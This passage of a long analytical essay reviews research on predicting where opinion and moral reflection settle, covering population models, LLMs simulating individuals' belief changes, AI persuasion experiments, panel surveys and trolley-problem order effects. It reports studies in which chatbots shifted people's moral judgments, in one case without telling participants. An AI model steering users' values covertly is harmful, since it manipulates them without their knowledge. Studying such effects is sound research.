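The random choices are equally likely to go to either side, but they make support settle at about 91% instead of 100%. If the advantage is half as large, support settles at about 84%, so the size of the advantage affects the endpoint as well as the speed. Polls would have trouble distinguishing the two rules early on, because at 60% support the original rule predicts a rise of 1.2 points in the next year and the new one predicts 1.1.

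Polls therefore provide little support for an endpoint of 100%, which comes mostly from the form of the equation. Any forecast that keeps adding the same amount to the log odds will eventually reach nearly 0% or 100%, including the trend forecast, which uses no theory about arguments. The endpoint is explicit in the sense that someone can read it from the sign of the drift without a rollout, but that would be true even if the drift were pure sampling error.

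Finally, a population's endpoint need not be anyone's considered view. In the model, people hear arguments from whoever they meet, so as an opinion spreads, they hear the case against it less often. A moral liberal who heard both sides equally often forever would never settle on one opinion. With *a* at 0.4, she would switch to the advantaged opinion with probability *s* when she heard the case for it, and away from it with probability 0.6*s* when she heard the case against it. In the long run she would hold the advantaged opinion 1/(2 − *a*) of the time, or 62.5%, while a moral conservative in the same position would hold it half the time.

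Each person responds to single arguments in exactly the same way in both situations, so a test of one-step predictions about individuals couldn't distinguish the situation where everyone ends up agreeing from the one where everyone keeps changing their mind. The agreement comes from a growing number of supporters making the case to everyone else, and it would happen even if nobody compared the two sides' arguments.

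## Language models predicting one person's change of mind

Polls track a whole population, but here we need to predict how the meat-eater in particular will respond to her friend's reply. Language models are obvious candidates because they can read both the reply and a description of her. Social scientists already use them as stand-ins for people in simulated debates, and in 2026 three groups of researchers compared such stand-ins with real people.

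A stand-in can make different kinds of errors that one overall score hides and that behave differently in a rollout. Its forecasts may be too high or too low on average, or right on average but wrong about most individuals. It may also be wrong about which arguments convince people, even when its predicted ratings are about right.

### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement from −2 to 2, read three comments and rated it again. They also ranked the comments from most to least convincing. The comments came from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against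 it.

Six language models then role-played each participant. Each model received the person's starting rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, along with the same three comments. It had to predict the person's new rating and ranking.

| Model | Average difference (person minus model) | Average size of individual error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
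| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 | −0.04 |

Errors in opposite directions cancel in the first column but not in the second, which is how GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest individual error. Only Llama's average in the first column clearly differs from zero after correcting for testing six models.

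An error of 0.64 on a five-point scale is hard to judge without a comparison, such as a forecast that nobody changes. That forecast would be exactly right about everyone who kept their rating. People kept their rating much more often than the models predicted, and those who changed it tended to move further than their simulated counterparts.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used records from the same forum, where the author of a post awards a "delta" to a reply that changed their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models played the author of the post, read each reply separately, and judged whether it had changed their view.

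Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since exactly half the replies had succeeded, these two models were right about 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The models' average errors varied much more than their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 only about 33%. MiniMax-M2.5 accepted almost exactly half, so its average error was near zero, but its predictions were wrong for 43.5% of the replies. When Chen and colleagues reworded the task so that Gemini predicted the author's response as an outside observer instead of playing the author, its acceptance rate fell from 80% to 20%.

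These scores probably understate how well a model could predict the responses of someone it knew well. The models saw the author's post but nothing about the author's background or earlier discussions. The labels are also imperfect, because a reply that earned no delta may still have contributed to a change of mind later in the discussion. But a forecaster for the meat-eater would also have incomplete information about her, and she might not notice or report every change of mind.

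### Which arguments convince

The last column of the table shows how closely each model's ranking of the three comments matched that of the person it was playing, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). All six models scored close to zero, so their rankings gave essentially no information about which comments the person had found convincing.

Prediction is difficult partly because participants disagreed with each other. One participant might rank a comment first and another rank it last, whereas a model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever participant it was simulating. Predicting an individual's ranking may therefore require knowing things about them that aren't in a demographic profile. For example, the meat-eater might be convinced by a comment about chickens because she once kept some.

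The models also systematically misjudged which replies persuade people. In the forum data, Chen and colleagues found that people were more likely to award a delta to replies whose vocabulary differed from that of the original post, a rough sign of new content. The models' predictions favored replies that stayed close to the post. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of people but, on average, 24% of simulated people, though this gap is uncertain because there were only about 60 such replies. The models also gave more weight than people did to replies that combined an emotional appeal with personal experience or expertise.

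Agreement between models and people was about as low for factual claims and policies as for value judgements, which made up 45% of the posts. So the models' difficulty doesn't seem specific to moral questions.

### Where the simulated person starts

Pohl and colleagues' results in the table depend on giving the model each person's actual starting view. When the models had to predict that view from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, they produced too few strong opinions, and all six models' predictions of the later ratings were clearly biased on average. Removing the demographic and personality details from the profiles, while keeping the actual starting views, made no consistent difference in the three models tested this way.

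In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) found similar problems when people respond to each other. They simulated 341 people who had completed three rounds of an earlier experiment. In each round, participants rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other people's ratings and reasons, could change their own rating, and chose whom to follow. The statements were true or false claims, so the experiment concerned factual beliefs more than moral ones.

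Twelve open models role-played the participants using short profiles of them. The highest correlation between the models' initial ratings and the real ones was 0.31. In the next stage, the models changed their ratings more than people did, and their changes correlated weakly with those of the people they were playing.

The models were also more conformist than people. Proma and colleagues correlated the change in a rating with the gap between that rating and the average rating shown. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55 for one. The models did better at choosing whom to follow. The average ratings of the people they chose correlated strongly with those of the people participants chose. But most of the models the team could test on this chose people further from their own starting view than participants did. In a rollout, this choice would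 affect which arguments the simulated person sees next.

### How the errors would build up

In a long rollout, a small constant error can outweigh larger random ones, because random errors partly cancel. Most models had no detectable average bias, but a bias too small to detect could still add up to a large error. GPT-5-Mini's average error was 0.011, and the reported p-value implies that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.08. At 0.08 per step, the error would reach 2.4 points after thirty steps, more than half the width of the scale. To know the total bias over 1,000 steps to within half a point, researchers would need roughly 20 million observed changes of mind, compared with the 1,173 that Pohl and colleagues collected.

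That calculation assumes errors never fade. If people's views follow a contraction with a factor of 0.9, each step shrinks earlier errors by at least 10%, so a constant error of 0.08 per step adds up to at most 0.8. How serious the bias is therefore depends on whether, and how strongly, people's views contract, which these experiments weren't designed to measure.

A model's errors can cancel out across people but still accumulate over time for one person. Suppose a model treats everyone as moderately open-minded. It overestimates how far stubborn people move and underestimates how far open-minded people move, so its average is right. But a stubborn person will probably be stubborn about the next argument too. If each argument moves her by one point out of 100 and the model predicts three, it is wrong by 40 points after 20 arguments. Its forecast of her endpoint would then be wrong, even though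 its forecast of average opinion could still be accurate. Distinguishing such persistent errors from random ones requires measuring the same people repeatedly on the same question.

A simulation that moves people too often and by too little can also get the average right but the distribution wrong. Suppose the meat-eater has a one-in-ten chance of moving 20 points after each argument and otherwise stays put, while her simulation moves two points every time. After ten arguments, both have moved 20 points on average. But there is a 35% chance that the real person hasn't moved at all, while the simulation has always moved exactly 20 points. If her endpoint depends on whether she crosses a boundary between basins, the two can have quite different chances of crossing it.

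The pull towards neutral answers could create an endpoint. Suppose a simulation moves everyone a tenth of the way to the middle of the scale, 0, at each step, while real people on average stay where they are. For someone who strongly agrees, at 2, the first error is only 0.2. After 20 simulated steps she is at about 0.24, and everyone else is near the middle too. Similarly, too much conformity would lead a simulated group to agree sooner than a real one. The model has an implicit endpoint in the sense that these simulations settle, but that endpoint reflects how the model answers questions, not what people would conclude.

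Errors about which argument convinces a person matter more if one side uses some kinds of argument more often than the other, as may happen in practice. If the case against factory farming relies on emotion more than the case for cheap meat does, a model that underweights emotion will underestimate how persuasive the case against factory farming is every time the subject comes up. Errors without a consistent direction would also matter if the order of arguments affects the outcome, because a simulated person who responds to the wrong argument early on may interpret later ones differently than the real person would.

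Pohl and colleagues call the combined problem *simulation drift*. Their models came close to people's average ratings only when given people's real starting views, but after the first step of a rollout, the model starts each step from its own output. Proma and colleagues treated every round as a separate sample, partly to prevent errors from cascading. This was a sensible way to test single rounds, but it doesn't measure the errors that would accumulate over a rollout.

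The model's own stated beliefs may also change while it simulates a person. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in up to 72.7% of cases when someone tried to persuade it with relevant facts. A long simulation fills the model's context with arguments, so researchers would have to check whether a change of mind reflects the simulated person or a shift in the model itself.

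### Newer models and purpose-built ones

The newest models in these comparisons, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, date from 2026, while GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. The twelve models Proma and colleagues tested came out in 2024 and 2025. Developers have since released stronger models, which may predict people better, but so far more capable models have not reliably done so. In Pohl and colleagues' main test, the lightweight Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6. In two other model families they tested, larger models generally made smaller individual errors, but average bias did not change consistently with size.

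Another approach is to build a predictor that explicitly tracks a person's beliefs. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) represented a simulated person as a small network of connected beliefs. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans might support the claim that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each incoming message into separate claims and estimates which beliefs each one supports or undermines. The program then raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs, updates the network, and has the language model write the person's reply.

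Moore and colleagues tested a persuader that merely repeated that a proposition was true, or that it was false. Ordinary simulated people changed their beliefs more in response to this repetition than to arguments from GPT-5. In one case, repetition raised a simulated person's belief that governments should be able to censor the internet from 0.03 to 0.92. The belief network avoided this strange behaviour, changing less in response to repetition than to arguments.

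Ordinary simulations could also be much easier to move in one direction than the other. On whether felons should regain the vote, one simulated person went from 0.01 to 0.93 when the persuader argued in favour, but another who started at 0.99 didn't move when the persuader argued against. In a rollout that alternated between the two sides, a simulation like this would tend to end up in favour whatever the real person thought. The belief network was about half as asymmetric as the better of two ordinary simulations.

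Moore and colleagues also checked the simulations against specific people. For one proposition, they asked 76 people about a set of related beliefs before and after a four-turn conversation. They then ran simulations from matching starting beliefs and compared the results with those of the real people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the belief network and 0.145 for both ordinary simulations. The error was 0.151 when they used another real person with similar starting beliefs as the forecast.

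A simulation can predict more accurately than a human stand-in just by giving less varied answers, so the simulations' lower error does not show that they understood these people better than other people do. Suppose people with the same starting beliefs end up at 20, 40 or 60 with equal probability. Always guessing 40 gives an average error of about 13, while guessing the answer of a randomly chosen person from the same group gives about 18. Moore and colleagues treat the result as a pilot, since the differences were small and few people were available for comparison.

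The belief network has an explicit state that researchers can inspect at every turn. Its numbers represent what the simulated person believes now, not where those beliefs would settle. To find that out, someone would still have to choose a series of messages and run the network on them.

### Persuading without predicting

Language models are much better at changing people's minds than these results might suggest. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems and human persuaders argued for positions on British policy in text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters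 did.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups they compared, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for less.

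A persuader can produce such effects without accurately predicting how any one person will respond. Suppose a message raises agreement by 30 points in 40% of people and leaves the rest unchanged. Sending it to everyone raises average agreement by 12 points. Someone who knows only that average and predicts a 12-point change for each person will be wrong by 14.4 points on average, which is more than the effect itself. Real responses can be about this uneven. In Moore and colleagues' conversations, about half the participants hardly changed their views, while the others changed substantially early on and then moved partway back.

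In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 participants and gave some models people's initial views and the reasons for them, and in some cases demographic and political details. This information increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, which suggests that persuasion does not depend mainly on modelling the individual. Telling models to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive, while telling them to reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values was less persuasive than the basic instruction.

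One of their methods did use prediction. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief, generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This made open models 2.32 points more persuasive but had a smaller effect on commercial ones.

Choosing among replies requires much less accuracy than forecasting a person. If the true effects of 12 replies are normally distributed and the predictor's scores correlate with them at only 0.2, the top-scoring reply will still be, on average, about a third of a standard deviation better than one chosen at random. The predictor could also overestimate every reply's effect by ten points without changing its top choice, whereas the same constant error would quickly ruin the forecast in a rollout.

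*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) more directly separated persuading a person from modelling them. In its game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policies by revealing facts about the policies. The target initially prefers a policy the persuader doesn't want. It would switch to the persuader's preferred policy if it learned two particular facts, but to the third policy if it learned all the facts. So the persuader has to work out what the target knows and values, then reveal some facts and withhold others.

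The first target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did very well when it could see what the target knew and valued. When it had to ask for this information, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. But when the targets were people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see information about the target. People respond to rhetoric that the program ignored. A newer model might persuade the program even when it has to ask, but o3's results show that persuasive success isn't evidence of an accurate model of the listener.

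Successful persuasion is even weaker evidence of knowing where the listener's reflection would end. In the conversations that Moore, Goodman and colleagues recorded, GPT-5 was instructed to argue for the proposition if the participant started at 50 or below and against it otherwise, so it didn't have to predict where the person would end up after hearing everything. Most of the movement may not last, since the AI's effect in the contest with debaters shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later.

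### What a test of a long rollout would require

None of these studies gives a simulated person dozens of arguments and compares the result with that of a real person who heard the same ones. The replay of four-turn conversations comes closest. A longer version could recruit several hundred people with different starting views about factory farming and give each person 40 arguments over a few months. Researchers would have to fix the arguments and their order in advance, because in a free conversation the next argument depends on the last reply, and the real and simulated person would soon hear different arguments.

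In the first run, the simulation would receive a person's starting views and the list of arguments, but none of her later answers. In the second, it would receive her real answer after every argument and predict only the next one. If only the second run did well, the first run's failure would come from feeding its own predictions back in, as with the pendulum over three magnets.

Researchers would also need to know how much error is unavoidable. They could estimate this by asking some people the same question twice, without an argument in between, and measuring how much their answers vary. They could then compare the simulation's accuracy with that of two simple forecasts, one that nobody changes their mind and one that everyone follows the average trend. Repeated questioning may itself make people more attached to the opinions they state. A comparison group that answered only at the beginning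 and the end would show how large this effect is.

Even if the simulation predicted poorly, the way its error grew would be informative. Between the 10th and 40th arguments, a constant bias would roughly quadruple the error, and independent random errors would roughly double it. If the error levelled off, that could mean old mistakes were fading, as they do under a contraction. But the error could also be stable if the simulation predicted a view near the middle for everyone, so researchers would have to check separately whether real people who began far apart were getting closer together.

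## How lasting and how order-dependent individual moral change is

Suppose the friend's reply has moved the meat-eater from 45 to 41. By next year, she might return to 45 as she forgets the reply, or she might stay at 41 and start from there when she hears the next argument. The reply might also have moved her to 41 only because she heard it second. Researchers have studied these possibilities by having people argue with chatbots, asking people the same questions over years, and showing people the same moral puzzles in different orders.

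### Two weeks after talking to a chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating, without telling the participant. It brought up mitigating considerations, such as pressure on the wrongdoer, if the first rating was above 5, and aggravating ones, such as irreversible harm, if it was below 5. In the other four rounds, a control chatbot discussed neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all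 eight acts again.

| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from only 26 people, because the others had given no rating low enough for the chatbot to argue upwards. Among all 47, the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower went from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81. The change between the second and third ratings wasn't statistically significant, whether the chatbot had argued upwards or downwards, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks. The conversations also had a small overall effect on how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoer deserved, but that effect had disappeared two weeks later.

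The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway. Suppose the meat-eater's usual rating of an act is 5, but she says anything from 3 to 7 depending on her mood. If researchers pick out the occasions when she said 3, her later ratings will average about 5 even if nobody talks to her. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Little of it happens within five minutes, because she is in the same mood and remembers what she just said. It shows up after two weeks, when her mood no longer depends on how she felt the first time.

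Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the control acts first rated above 5 from those first rated below 5. Neither group's ratings had moved just after the neutral conversation, so regression doesn't explain the persuading chatbot's immediate effect. Two weeks later, however, the high control ratings had fallen, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. They take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the effect of persuasion is the difference between those ratings and what they would have been without it, and that difference shrank when the control ratings fell. For example, if the ratings would have dropped by 0.3 without the chatbot, it caused only a little over half of the drop from 7.48 to 6.81.

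Another weakness is that everyone above 5 heard mitigating considerations and everyone below 5 heard aggravating ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those considerations from the effect of discussing an act for five minutes, which might make anyone's rating more moderate. The scale also lets someone at 7.5 move down by 6.5 points but up by only 1.5, and *The Geometry of Belief Change* (Epstein, 2025) shows that such uneven room for movement affects people's second answers in surveys. Choosing the direction of the argument at random would deal with both problems.

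These numbers also don't establish a contraction. The gap between the low and high ratings fell from 4.3 points to 2.7 during the conversations, which is consistent with a contraction by a factor of about 0.6. But a contraction brings people together when they hear the *same* argument, and here the two sides heard opposite ones. The gap would have narrowed in the same way if people had moved in whichever direction the chatbot argued.

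### Chatbots that argue from rules or from consequences

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, did assign the direction at random. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one from overall consequences. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone.

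In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the best overall result, so moral rules and consequences conflict. The other ten describe similar acts with smaller benefits, so that both count against the act. A method called *process dissociation* uses the two sets to calculate separate scores for a person's concern with consequences, *U*, and with rules, *D*:

*U* = (share of harmful acts rejected when the benefits are small) − (share rejected when the benefits are large)

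*D* = (share rejected when the benefits are large) / (1 − *U*).

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts with small benefits and six of the ten with large benefits has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. The two scores can change independently, whereas in a simple count of rejected acts, more concern for consequences would look like less concern for rules. Lyu and colleagues report both scores on a scale where people typically differ by about 1.

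| Score | Chatbot | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rules | Consequence-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Consequence-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own reasoning and left the other roughly unchanged. This experiment had no group without a chatbot, so the best measure of persistence is the difference between the two groups, who answered the same dilemmas equally often. Their scores were almost equal at the start. On the rules score, the groups were 0.90 apart just after the discussions and 0.52 apart two weeks later. On the consequences score, the gap went from 0.94 to 0.77. So about three fifths of the gap in rules scores and four fifths of the gap in consequences scores remained, though some people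 may have remembered their earlier answers.

In a second experiment, with 274 Americans and a control group, the effects extended to questions the chatbots hadn't discussed. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rules scores, and in Lyu and colleagues' analysis this rise was associated with less willingness to vote for each of 11 new policies, on subjects including abortion rights and the torture of terrorists. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect. The experiment randomized the chatbots but not the scores, so the evidence that the scores caused the policy views is weaker than the evidence that the chatbots changed the scores.

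Each person was assigned a chatbot at random. Two people with the same views in the first week could therefore hold different views in the fourth, and studying them more closely beforehand would not have shown who would end up with which views. If such shifts last and add up, where a person's reflection ends depends on who chooses the arguments she hears.

But two weeks is too short to show that the shifts last. The gap on the rules score fell from 0.90 to 0.52 in that time. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion every two weeks, it would be 0.10 by the eighth week and about 0.03 by the twelfth, as people returned to their old views. Alternatively, people might have lost two fifths of the shift in the first few days and then stayed at a new attractor, in which case the gap would still be 0.52 in the eighth week. Both histories fit the three measurements exactly, so a single later survey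 could help a lot to tell them apart. Most of the effect of the AI systems that competed against elite debaters had gone after five to ten months, which suggests that these shifts may fade too, but those conversations were about British policy, not moral principles.

### The same question every two years

Surveys that return to the same people over several years can show what happens to a change of view over much longer periods. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey, which between 2006 and 2014 interviewed groups of Americans three times each, two years apart. They compared two simple models of a person's answer *y* in wave *t*:

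settled dispositions: *y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ

active updating: *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ.

*U* is the person's fixed baseline (unrelated to the consequences score above), and *v*ₜ is everything else that affects her answer on that occasion, such as the news, her mood or a misread question. Under settled dispositions, the effect of *v*ₜ is gone by the next interview, whereas under active updating it becomes part of the starting point for every later answer.

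The models disagree about what to expect from someone who has changed her answer. Suppose the meat-eater says 40 in the first wave and 60 in the second. If she has a settled disposition, both answers are equally good evidence of her baseline, so the best forecast for the third wave is their average, 50. If she is updating, the best forecast is 60, and her first answer adds nothing. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two forecasts in one equation:

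expected *y*₃ = α + β[φ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)*y*₁].

The weight φ is 0.5 if the first two answers are equally informative about the third, and approaches 1 if only the second matters. The other number, β, measures how well the first two together predict the third.

One question asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three waves, 257 changed their answer between the first and the second. If all the changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have given their second answer again in the third wave. The actual number was 147, so there is evidence of lasting change for only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample. This question's φ was 0.62, higher than for three quarters of the other questions.

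Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for 75 and only weak evidence for most of the rest. The clearest exceptions included party membership, which other people can see and institutions help to maintain, and gay rights, which politicians and the press were debating intensely at the time. On some questions, such as whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, only people under about 30 seemed to make lasting changes. The average participant in the Hong Kong experiment was 23, so the same conversations might have had a smaller lasting effect on people of 50.

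A follow-up paper, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), fitted the models to all three answers instead of only predicting the last. It analysed each question separately in each group of respondents, which gave 536 datasets. A settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71% of them and an updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Only three questions favoured updating in every group: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it.

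The main challenge came from studies that followed people for longer. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, analysed 428 measures from six long-running surveys in five countries. The study found strong evidence that people change persistently as they move through life, though these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, the two sides reached different conclusions because they asked whether people change and neglected how much. It analyses 609 questions from seven surveys and finds that lasting change is common but generally small. A baseline that moves slowly over decades would fit both sets of results.

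### What repeated surveys can miss

Small changes could still matter for the endpoint, and Kiley and Vaisey's method can miss two of the most important kinds. If everyone became five points more opposed to factory farming between waves, which is the kind of drift moral argument theory relies on, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would stay the same. If everyone's views moved closer to a common average while keeping their order, β would absorb the change, and a low β can also mean that people answer at random. A population could therefore be converging on a single view while φ indicated only settled dispositions. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge both limitations. They also note that measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5, so people probably update somewhat more than their estimates suggest.

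The averages also don't identify the people who changed. Average opinion on factory farming may rise by two points because everyone moved a little, because a few people moved a lot, or because 30% went up by 20 points while another 20% went down by 20. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, simulated many such mixtures and compared them with real surveys, including one on legalizing marijuana. Quite different mixtures could produce the same data, and the method could reliably identify the individuals who had changed only under very narrow conditions. To predict the meat-eater's own endpoint, a forecaster needs to know whether she is one of the people who changed.

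### What a baseline would give a predictor

If the settled-dispositions model is right about someone, predicting her next answer well requires knowing where her answers settle, because her baseline *U* is the best forecast both of her next answer and of her answer in ten years. If her answers typically vary by five points around *U*, a predictor that has learned *U* will typically be off by five points however far ahead it forecasts. Training a model only to predict next answers would therefore tend to give it an explicit endpoint.

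Under pure updating, the best forecast of a person's view is her last answer. If her view typically moves by five points between waves, that forecast is off by about five points after one wave and 25 points after 25 waves. She has no endpoint, so even a perfect predictor of her next answer would not include one.

Vaisey and Kiley's general model includes cases in between. The expected next answer is α + ρ*y*ₜ₋₁ + *U*, where ρ is the share of a change that remains at the next wave. For any ρ between 0 and 1, this is a contraction with a fixed point at (α + *U*)/(1 − ρ), so each person has her own attractor. If ρ is 0.5 and α + *U* is 25, the meat-eater's attractor is 50, and an event that moves her to 60 leaves her at about 55 two years later. Vaisey and Kiley warn against reading their estimates of ρ as a rate of change, because a few people who changed a lot can produce a high value.

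The chatbot experiments fit this picture. A shift that loses two fifths of its size every two weeks would be undetectable after two years, and one that loses a fifth would be well under 1% of its original size. Both would look temporary in a survey with waves two years apart. *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* uses the evidence of stable baselines to question how much short interventions can reduce hostility between parties. Surveys every few months would help connect the experimental evidence with the long-term survey evidence. Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, tried waves three months apart and planned to extend the analysis to six waves.

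A measurable baseline is still different from the view a person would reach on reflection. Kiley and Vaisey think that most baselines form before adulthood, so the meat-eater may keep returning to 45 because of how her family talked about animals. Her surroundings may also keep her there, since after any argument she goes home to the same friends and dinners. Vaisey and Kiley say that settled attitudes may change permanently if circumstances change. Years of serious thought about meat would be a large change in circumstances. Few people in these surveys can have done that between interviews, so the surveys show where people's answers return when they mostly don't reflect.

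### The order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether professional philosophers, who spend years thinking about moral questions, are less affected by the order in which they see pairs of well-known puzzles. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. Some participants judged Switch first and others judged Push first.

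People who see Switch first usually approve of diverting the trolley and then disapprove of pushing the man. Those who see Push first also disapprove of pushing, but many then judge diverting the trolley more harshly than they otherwise would. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order affected judgments of Switch more than judgments of Push, so people who saw Push first were more likely to treat the two cases as equivalent. The effects were about as large in philosophers as in the two comparison groups, and philosophers with a PhD who specialized in ethics were no less affected.

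This alone doesn't prove that the order of moral considerations affects where people end up. One group judged Switch before hearing of Push, and the other judged it afterwards. Perhaps anyone who has thought about Push becomes more doubtful about Switch, and the first group would also have lowered its rating if asked again. A fair test has to compare people who have all seen both cases.

After judging the cases, participants in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study considered the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means is not. The doctrine offers a reason to accept Switch and reject Push. By then everyone had seen the same cases, but the order in which philosophers had seen them still influenced whether they endorsed the doctrine, in line with how they had judged the cases. Like the two halving arguments,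 these updates don't commute, and they affected a principle that many philosophers would use to judge new cases.

The evidence on principles is less consistent than the evidence on cases. Philosophers also showed the effect for a principle about moral luck, which concerns whether a careless person is more to blame if someone happens to get hurt, but not for a principle that distinguishes harmful acts from harmful omissions. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern. No obvious theory predicts this, so the size of the effect on any particular principle remains uncertain.

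The effect on cases has held up better. Several other teams have found that seeing Push first makes ordinary participants harsher about Switch. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) again found order effects in philosophers, at least as large as those in other academics. Making some participants wait before answering, and encouraging them to use the time to consider different versions of the case, didn't reduce the effect. It was also no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem well, claimed expertise on the issue, or said they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

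These results weaken the *expertise defense*, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes as the argument that experiments on untrained people give no reason to distrust trained intuitions. The results also cast doubt on finding endpoints by asking people whether they have made up their minds. Someone can sincerely report a settled view and still give a different answer because of the case she read a minute earlier.

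A defender of reflection can reply that a pause in a questionnaire is hardly reflection, and that the effect of case order might last only an afternoon. On this view, the order would briefly shift a philosopher's answer about double effect, but she would return to her settled view once she had forgotten which case came first. The experiments can't rule this out, because they measured each person's judgments in a single sitting. They also didn't give the two groups further arguments to see whether their views would converge.

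Researchers could test the reply by asking the same philosophers about the doctrine again several months later, without showing them the cases. If the two groups then agreed, a predictor could treat the order as noise. If they still differed, it would probably be because the philosophers had kept using the principle they endorsed the first time. A forecast of where their reflection ends would then have to include which case they read first.

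## Groups that discuss the same question separately

Researchers cannot compare the views the meat-eater would reach in two separate lives, but they can make a similar comparison with groups. They divide people at random, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance, and have each group consider the same question without hearing from the others. The groups should approach the same view if reflection has one endpoint, but may settle on different views if it has several, even though no observer could have told the groups apart beforehand.

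### Ten separate worlds

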